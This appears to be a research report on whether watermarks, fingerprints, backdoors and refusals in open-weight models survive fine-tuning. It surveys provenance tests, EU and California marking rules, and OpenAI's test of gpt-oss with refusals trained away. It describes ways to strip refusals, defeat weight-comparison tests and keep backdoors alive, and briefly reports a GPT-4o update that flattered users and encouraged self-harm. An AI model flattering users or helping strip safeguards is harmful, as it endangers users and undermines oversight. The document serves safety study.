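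On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the certificate guaranteed that all the triggers would still work if the weights moved a distance of up to 0.6, and 51% of them at a distance of up to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights beyond this range during the first pass through the data, by almost 3 at a low learning rate and about 20 at a higher one.

A much larger radius wouldn't make sense, because some weight changes of length 1.8 reduce the network's accuracy to 8%, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning moves the weights ten times as far and the network still works, so distance is a poor predictor of damage here too.

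The watermark lasted much longer in practice than the certificate guaranteed, at least for an owner with access to the weights. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the noisy test still gave a score of 100%. But the triggers worked only 9% to 11% of the time when Bansal and colleagues showed them to the network without noise. That is about chance, and slightly less than an ordinary watermark scored. An owner who could only send pictures to a suspect service would not have detected the watermark. A stronger attack, which trained the network to imitate its own answers while keeping its weights small, reduced even the noisy score to zero.

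The ceiling on information-based certificates doesn't apply to this certificate, because rewriting a network moves its weights and so changes the distance. For the same reason, the certificate doesn't cover most rewritten networks. A thief could move the weights far outside the certified radius without changing any of the network's outputs.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove a more general result about tasks in which a model sorts inputs into two classes. They show that every such task that a model can learn has at least one of the following:

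- **A watermark:** the owner can make a set of ordinary-looking questions that a thief with limited computing power will answer wrongly. Someone who trained an independent model with enough computing power could answer them correctly, so the owner wouldn't mistake that model for a stolen copy.
- **A defence:** someone can train a model that answers hostile questions correctly or detects that they are hostile.
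- **A transferable attack:** someone can make ordinary-looking questions that fool every defender with the same resources, whatever model the defender uses.

The proof treats watermark removal as a game. The owner chooses questions, and the thief tries to answer them correctly or recognize them as a test. If the thief has a strategy that usually wins, anyone can use that strategy as a defence. Otherwise, the owner has questions that usually beat the thief. These questions form a watermark if an independent model could answer them, and a transferable attack if it couldn't.

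Głuch and colleagues use encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack, but inputs in that task can have several correct answers, which the main theorem doesn't allow. They also show that every task below a certain complexity has a defence, and that some of these tasks have a watermark too.

The theorem guarantees very little protection in practice. If learning the task takes S operations, the watermark is guaranteed to survive only against thieves who can use far fewer than √S. If training took a trillion operations, that limit is far fewer than a million, while fine-tuning with a thousandth of the original computation would take a billion.

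### Which limits apply to all three properties

The argument for the ceiling applies to any quantity that rewriting leaves unchanged, not only information. A watermark's detection rate, a backdoor's attack success rate and a chat model's refusal rate depend only on the model's outputs, so rewriting doesn't change them either. None of these scores, measured at release, can guarantee that the watermark, backdoor or refusals will survive a given number of training steps.

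Gradient compatibility and curvature change when someone rewrites the model, so the ceiling doesn't rule them out as a basis for a guarantee. But a developer measures them on the released weights, and an attacker can rewrite the model before training it. These measurements are more useful for predicting the effects of incidental change, because a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to rewrite it first.

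Blocking further training can preserve any of the three properties, but an attacker who lifts the block exposes all of them to ordinary training. This matters most for refusals, which very little training can remove, and may matter little for a fingerprint whose keys are still secret.

The one-step recovery result is about abilities a model lacks. It limits what developers can claim for filtering and unlearning, and the same reasoning applies to a backdoor that someone believes they have erased. The result doesn't address whether a watermark that is still present will last. The theorem about watermarks, defences and transferable attacks covers only hidden questions with wrong answers, so it applies to trigger-based marks and backdoors in classifiers but not to statistical text watermarks or refusals.

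The mathematics behind certified watermarks would work for any score, including a refusal rate, but the guarantee covers only the median score across many noisy copies of the model. A watermark's owner can choose to test a suspect model that way. Someone who has removed a model's refusals will run it without the noise, so the certificate wouldn't limit what the model does for that person. Christ and colleagues' theorem on unremovable watermarks doesn't apply to refusals either, because it depends on the attacker not knowing a secret key.

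## Tracing a modified model to its source

Nobody can yet guarantee that a watermark will survive further training, but an investigator who only wants to identify a model's source may not need that guarantee. A faint trace of the watermark can be enough if there is plenty of material to examine.

An investigator may want to trace a text or a model. A newspaper that receives a suspicious letter may want to know whether a particular model wrote it, and can use a weight watermark to find out. A developer who tries a rival's chatbot may want to know whether the rival built it by fine-tuning the developer's own model. The developer can use a fingerprint to check, by sending the chatbot the secret key. A fingerprint doesn't help the newspaper, because whoever produced the letter had no reason to put the key in the prompt.

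The developer can also check for a weight watermark by asking the chatbot for as much text as the detector needs. But a positive result wouldn't prove that the rival had copied any weights, because a model can pick up the watermark by training on watermarked text.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that a share q of the suspect model's tokens are on KGW's green lists, compared with a share γ in unmarked text. After T tokens, the detector's average score is

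z ≈ s√T, where s = (q − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ))

Here s is the signal per token. The number of extra green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, but its random variation grows only with the square root of the length. If fine-tuning cuts the signal to a quarter, the detector needs 16 times as much text to reach the same score. The table shows average scores when γ is 25%. A score above 2.33 counts as a detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

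| Length of text | 45% of tokens green | 30% of tokens green |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 200 tokens | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 800 tokens | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 3,200 tokens | 26.1 | 6.5 |

A watermark that seems ruined in a short test may therefore still be useful. After long fine-tuning on web text, Gloaguen and colleagues could detect the distilled KGW watermark in only 22% of 200-token texts, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the detection scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this implies an average z-score of about 0.87. At the same signal strength per token and the same false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 95% of texts about 2,800 tokens long.

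The investigator can reach that length by pooling many short texts, such as all the posts from one account, but only if they come from the same source. If the model wrote one post in ten, the average signal falls to a tenth and the investigator needs 100 times as much text. Pooling can't help when there is only a single post of 50 tokens, and repeated sentences add no new evidence. If training has removed the signal completely, the average score stays at zero however much text there is.

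Long texts also magnify small errors in the detector. Suppose a key puts 26% of ordinary English on its green lists, but the detector assumes 25%. Over 200 tokens the error hardly matters. Over 10,000 tokens it raises the average score of unmarked text to 2.3, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts would flag about half of them. This is especially concerning for detectors without a false-alarm guarantee, such as the one Bakshi and colleagues built for OpenStamp.

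Evidence of a fingerprint builds up key by key instead of token by token, and much faster. Unmarked models almost never give the secret answer, so one success in eight attempts is strong evidence that the model has the fingerprint, but it doesn't show who planted it.

### Comparing the weights of two models

A developer has to plant a watermark or fingerprint before releasing the model. Training also leaves unintended traces that statistical tests can find years later.

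*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's hidden units to test whether two models were trained independently. Each layer has thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. The random weights at the start of training influence which unit does which job, so two models trained separately have their units in unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned copy keeps the order of the model it came from.

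The test has three steps:

1. In each layer, it pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other.
2. It measures how well the positions of the paired units agree.
3. It works out how often unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance, and combines the results from all the layers into one p-value.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after splitting off from Llama 2. Text watermarks in a Llama 2 model became nearly undetectable after about 8 million tokens of further training. Llemma's training was roughly 90,000 times longer, though the comparison isn't quite fair because this test uses the weights directly and a watermark detector uses only a short text.

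Gradient compatibility may explain why this trace lasts so well. The order of the units does not affect the output, so changing it cannot reduce the loss on any training data, whereas training on ordinary text works directly against a watermark.

The test also avoided false alarms on very similar models. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

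However, anyone can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that shuffling doesn't affect. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The second test pairs up the units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

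This test also worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced each of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks (the parts that contain these units), one at a time, with a new block trained from scratch to imitate it. Each time, the test detected the relationship in the replaced block. The second test has no proven false-alarm rate, but its scores on 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as true p-values would be. It can also compare models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta probably kept when it made the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

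Neither test can show which of two related models is the parent, or whether both came from a third model. Both tests also detect no relation between a distilled model and its teacher if the distilled model started from its own random weights. The investigator needs the weights of both models, which a company with a private chatbot is unlikely to hand over.

### Training order as evidence

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model derives from a developer's own without access to the suspect model's weights. A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain beneath newer writing. Similarly, language models retain traces of older training examples but memorize recent ones slightly better. A developer who kept a record of the training order can take a random sample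 of examples, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and check whether later examples tend to score higher. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it accumulates in the same way as a watermark. For a correlation ρ over n examples, the test score is approximately

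t ≈ ρ√n

A correlation of 0.01 gives a score of 1 over 10,000 examples and 10 over a million. An unrelated model would reach a score of 10 by chance about once in 10²³ tests. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting the scores of a model known to be unrelated removes some of this noise and reduces the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three Pythia models that were hardest to detect had also become much worse at predicting their original training data, with a loss between 4.5 and 5.6 instead of about 3.

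Further training weakened the trace but didn't erase it. One OLMo model trained on 544 billion more tokens after the part of training that the test examined. The test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but it needed 64 million tokens of queries. Another trained on 2.3 trillion more, and the test needed 256 million tokens to bring the p-value below 10⁻⁴. The test also suggested that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a popular research model, had trained on a different version of its data from the one named in its documentation.

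The same idea is far less effective when the investigator has only a text. One method counts how many eight-token phrases the text shares with each batch of training data, then checks whether later batches share more. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the first 100,000 steps of its training as the record. The table shows median p-values for text from the model at step 100,000 and after further training.

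| Further training steps | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 43,000 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Few investigators will have that much text from one source, but a social media company might. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using the method to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a particular model.

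Their other method needs far less text. It repeats the last part of the model's training several times, with the data in a new random order each time, then tests whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied widely because there were only two copies. In tests on very small models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of its pretraining data, even with 32,000 tokens of text.

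So the traces that nobody planted are better than planted marks for showing that one model descends from another, but worse for identifying the source of a short text. Many developers also keep their training data secret, which prevents outsiders from checking a claim based on training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

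### Marking duties in the European Union

Lawmakers have concentrated on whether people can recognize AI-generated content, not on which model produced it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

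The duty applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, not to models themselves. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company that provides only a general-purpose model falls outside Article 50, although the European Commission encourages it to add marks at the model level. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the article.

People who modify a system can take on the duty themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that changes an existing generative system with new training data and offers it under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system, while the original provider stays responsible for the old one. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose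 models, but Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that someone who modifies such a model takes on those duties only if the modification is significant.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a way to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Meta and Mistral, which have both released open-weight models. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They may restrict the detector to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks.

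Bontcheva and colleagues encourage but don't require developers to add watermarks at the model level. The first draft went further and suggested that developers of open-weight models should encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. The final code's robustness tests cover changes to the content, such as paraphrasing, translation and cropping, as well as deliberate attempts to remove the mark from it. They don't include fine-tuning, merging or other changes to the weights. The code also doesn't set a minimum detection rate, and companies test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist.

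A company that fine-tunes an open model and sells access to it can therefore comply without a durable watermark in the weights, by adding KGW or a similar watermark in its own sampling software after fine-tuning. The code also allows the company to rely on a watermark that the original developer put in the weights, and on the developer's test results. But the developer ran those tests before the company changed the model. If the company only quantized the model, the watermark may well still work, but after full fine-tuning on ordinary text the company would need to add its own.

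Weight watermarks matter most when the person running the model doesn't watermark its output. Someone who downloads a model to write fake reviews is unlikely to install watermarking software, whatever the law requires. A mark in the weights would still make the reviews detectable if the model is unmodified and the reviews are long or numerous enough. But many downloaded models have already been fine-tuned, so their text may carry little of the mark even if the user never tries to remove it.

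### California and the sites that host models

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires providers to include a hidden disclosure that is, where technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This requirement applies to the disclosure in the content, not to the model's ability to keep adding it after someone changes the weights. The law covers providers with more than a million monthly users and also requires them to offer a free detection tool. Their duties began on 2 August 2026, after an amendment that, according to Z107.7 FM's *New AI Transparency and Companion Chatbot Laws going into effect statewide* (2026), extended the original deadline.

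The same amendment, AB 853, will affect open-weight models more directly. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that lacks the disclosures the law requires. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a hosting platform is any website or application that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, free or for a fee. Hugging Face fits that description. It is less clear what the platform must do about a modified image generator from someone with only a few hundred users, since the duty to include disclosures applies only to large providers.

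If the ban does cover modified models, persistence will matter much more in California than in the EU, because the platform distributes weights and doesn't control the software that people run them with. We can't tell from the evidence on text watermarks whether marks in image, video and audio models last long enough. A platform could check an upload by generating samples and running the original provider's free detection tool on them. If the uploader hasn't named the parent model, comparing weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, might help the platform work out which provider's tool to use.

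## What the shared limits mean for safeguards on open weights

If a watermark has lost most of its strength, an investigator can still detect it by collecting more text. A developer can't make up for weakened refusals this way, because extra attempts help the person asking, who needs only one success. The same is true of someone using a backdoor that fires only occasionally. If fine-tuning leaves a model that refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, independently at each attempt, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

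One altered copy also matters more for refusals than for watermarks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organizations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Ordinary users don't need to do any difficult work, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish a copy that anyone can download. By contrast, if one copy in a thousand loses its watermark, the owner can still trace the other 999.

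Losing some of a model's refusals matters less when nobody is trying to get around them. A school's homework chatbot that still refuses 95% of harmful requests will prevent most of the harm that students might encounter by accident.

### What a claim of resistance should state

A developer therefore needs separate claims about incidental changes to the weights and deliberate attempts to remove a safeguard. The first might be: "After fine-tuning on any of these 20 common data sets at ordinary settings, the model complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests." The second needs more detail: "In 200 attempts, a skilled team with the weights, 1,000 harmful examples and $10,000 of computing time never raised compliance above 5% without reducing the model's general ability by at least a tenth."

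Whether the second claim holds depends on the attacker, budget and threshold it specifies. Developers already have some practice in specifying the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reviews how major developers describe potential attackers. The budget should cover data and labour as well as training steps, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the training data is much of an obstacle.

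The number of attempts matters because failed attacks are weak evidence that a safeguard is robust. If 40 randomly chosen attack settings all fail, as many as 7% of all settings could still succeed, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 more random settings would expect about seven to work.

Testers should also try versions of the model that they have rewritten to train faster. No team can try every rewriting, so the smallest number of steps found is only an upper limit on the model's resistance. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have hardly studied pruning, merging, quantization or distillation as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering.

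Few developers publish anything of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only one, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, described tests in which the developer tampered with the model, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

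### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's refusals would fail, rather than trying to show that they would last, and measured what the model could do without them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The imagined attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

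Researchers used reinforcement learning to bring an open-weight model's refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability, and then trained it further in biology and hacking. On a test requiring long answers about biological threats, the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a developer who tested only that version would have learned nothing about the model's biological knowledge.

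OpenAI's threshold was "High capability", which in biology means giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In simulated computer networks, it completed no attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

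This is a sounder basis for a release than any published claim about durable refusals, because the decision would stand even if every refusal disappeared. But it depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker, and Wallace and colleagues accept that better data or software might have drawn more capability out of the model. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to what people could already download. They warn against relying on that comparison alone, since a series of small increases could still add up to a dangerous level of capability.

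The method also cannot justify publishing a model that fails the test. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues. They say safe releases will then probably need new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

### Locking up a skill or leaving it out

If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, its developer can try to leave out the dangerous skill, so that an attacker has to teach the model that skill instead of just removing the refusals.

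OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without the halving. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. A model trained on half as much biology text still learns the subject, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the far stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

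In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
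| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

One likely reason is that the cuts came late. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after pretraining. If Moonshot made the cuts only in that later training, whatever K3 had already learned about hacking remained in the weights. Another likely reason is that finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering because it is closely tied to defending computers.

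Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that measure the cuts worked, since they put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. They do much less to stop an attacker, who can download DeepSeek's model. The figures also describe K3.1 Pro before anyone has trained it further. Moonshot could test whether the cuts last by fine-tuning both versions on hacking tasks and measuring how much training it takes to close the 9.5-point gap.

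Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available. They are right that nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned, but people can still teach it. Doing so cost only about $80 for the protein models that had never seen viral proteins. Filtering also takes skills away from people with good reasons to use them. Security teams that run open models on their own computers to look for flaws in their software would have to teach the model the missing skill.

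### Releasing in stages

Some developers now offer a model through their own service before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. On 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Moonshot then published the weights.

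Z.AI, another Chinese developer and a co-author of the framework by Tse and colleagues, took more steps with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before a wider group gained access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards or trains it to do harm. They would restrict or stage access to a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, methods, tools or form of release, and checking periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up.

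The speed of recent progress supports that last recommendation. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, even with the cuts.

Staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but the last stage, publishing the weights, is irreversible. Casper and colleagues discuss intermediate stages in which part of the model stays on the developer's server. Researchers don't yet know how hard it would be for users to reconstruct the missing part of a large model. If a model would be unacceptably dangerous without its refusals, no existing test of their durability is strong enough to justify publishing the weights.

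### When the durable behaviour is a mistake

If researchers learn to make a trained behaviour last, they will also make it harder to correct. Let B be the smallest number of training steps that can push a behaviour below some threshold, whatever data the trainer uses. An attacker who wants to remove the behaviour and a hospital that wants to correct it both have to push it below that threshold, so both need at least B steps.

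A defence could avoid this by resisting only harmful training, but harmful and legitimate training data may look much the same. To fix a model that wrongly refuses to discuss drug doses with nurses, a developer would train it on helpful answers to requests that it now declines, and an attacker would use the same kind of examples. Zhang and colleagues found that different refusals change the weights in very similar directions. It may therefore be hard to protect the refusals a developer wants while leaving the mistaken ones easy to remove.

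Methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve behaviour that nobody meant to keep, such as a backdoor, and a block on all further training certainly would. Fragility sometimes helps when the behaviour is unwanted. For example, Huang and colleagues' misaligned models stopped giving bad answers after a few training steps on benign data.

A developer can get around part of the problem by keeping an unprotected copy of the model, correcting that copy and publishing a new version. This does not fix copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Tse and colleagues note that correcting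 an open model works only if the people who build on it choose to adopt the correction.

The users of an old copy of a model are the people most likely to fix it, and a durable safeguard makes that harder. This drawback is smallest when the behaviour is narrow and few people could have a good reason to change it, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. It is largest for broad values and styles of answering, where a developer is more likely to have made a mistake and users are more likely to disagree.

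### Should open models be hard to change?

Governments have not settled how to treat open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a debate over whether some of them should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or receive exemptions.

Tse and colleagues make a strong case for durable safeguards. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether its safety training survives. They also argue that the danger of an ability depends on how well society has prepared for it. On that view, even a temporary safeguard is useful if it gives people time to repair software or screen DNA orders better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise urges developers to invest in safeguards that keep working after people modify a model, and cites TAR as a promising example.

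The delay can be too short for anyone to prepare. At high learning rates, TAR lasted only a few dozen training steps. *Beyond the Binary* calls such methods early-stage, so its argument supports further research more than reliance on existing methods. Casper and colleagues doubt that companies will fund enough of that research, because companies have little incentive to do so and any safeguard will resist only a limited amount of tampering.

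Gomes argues for keeping capable models open and adaptable. Training a leading model takes computing power that most countries lack. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered the chips used for AI. In countries without that computing power, adapting a published model is one of the few ways to get a system suited to local languages and institutions. Gomes argues that restricting access would push many users towards foreign services or unofficial channels that are harder to oversee. Restricting access also wouldn't stop all removal of refusals, because customers can strip them from closed models too when the provider sells fine-tuning.

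Gomes would put some of the controls in the chips, which could record training runs and limit unapproved ones. This has a weakness that Gomes partly acknowledges. Removing refusals takes very little computing power, many people can run small models on ordinary computers, and older chips have no such controls.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gomes objects to restricting access, and a safeguard that protected only a few narrow refusals would still let a health ministry teach a model the ministry's language and procedures. But a method such as SpecDef, which obstructs every kind of training, would take away most of what Gomes values in open models.

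Much therefore depends on who is delayed, and for how long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that release reviews examine this for decisions to withhold a model's weights. The unmeasured quantities it lists include how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who act only because a public release makes it easy. Developers could ask the same questions about a durable safeguard.
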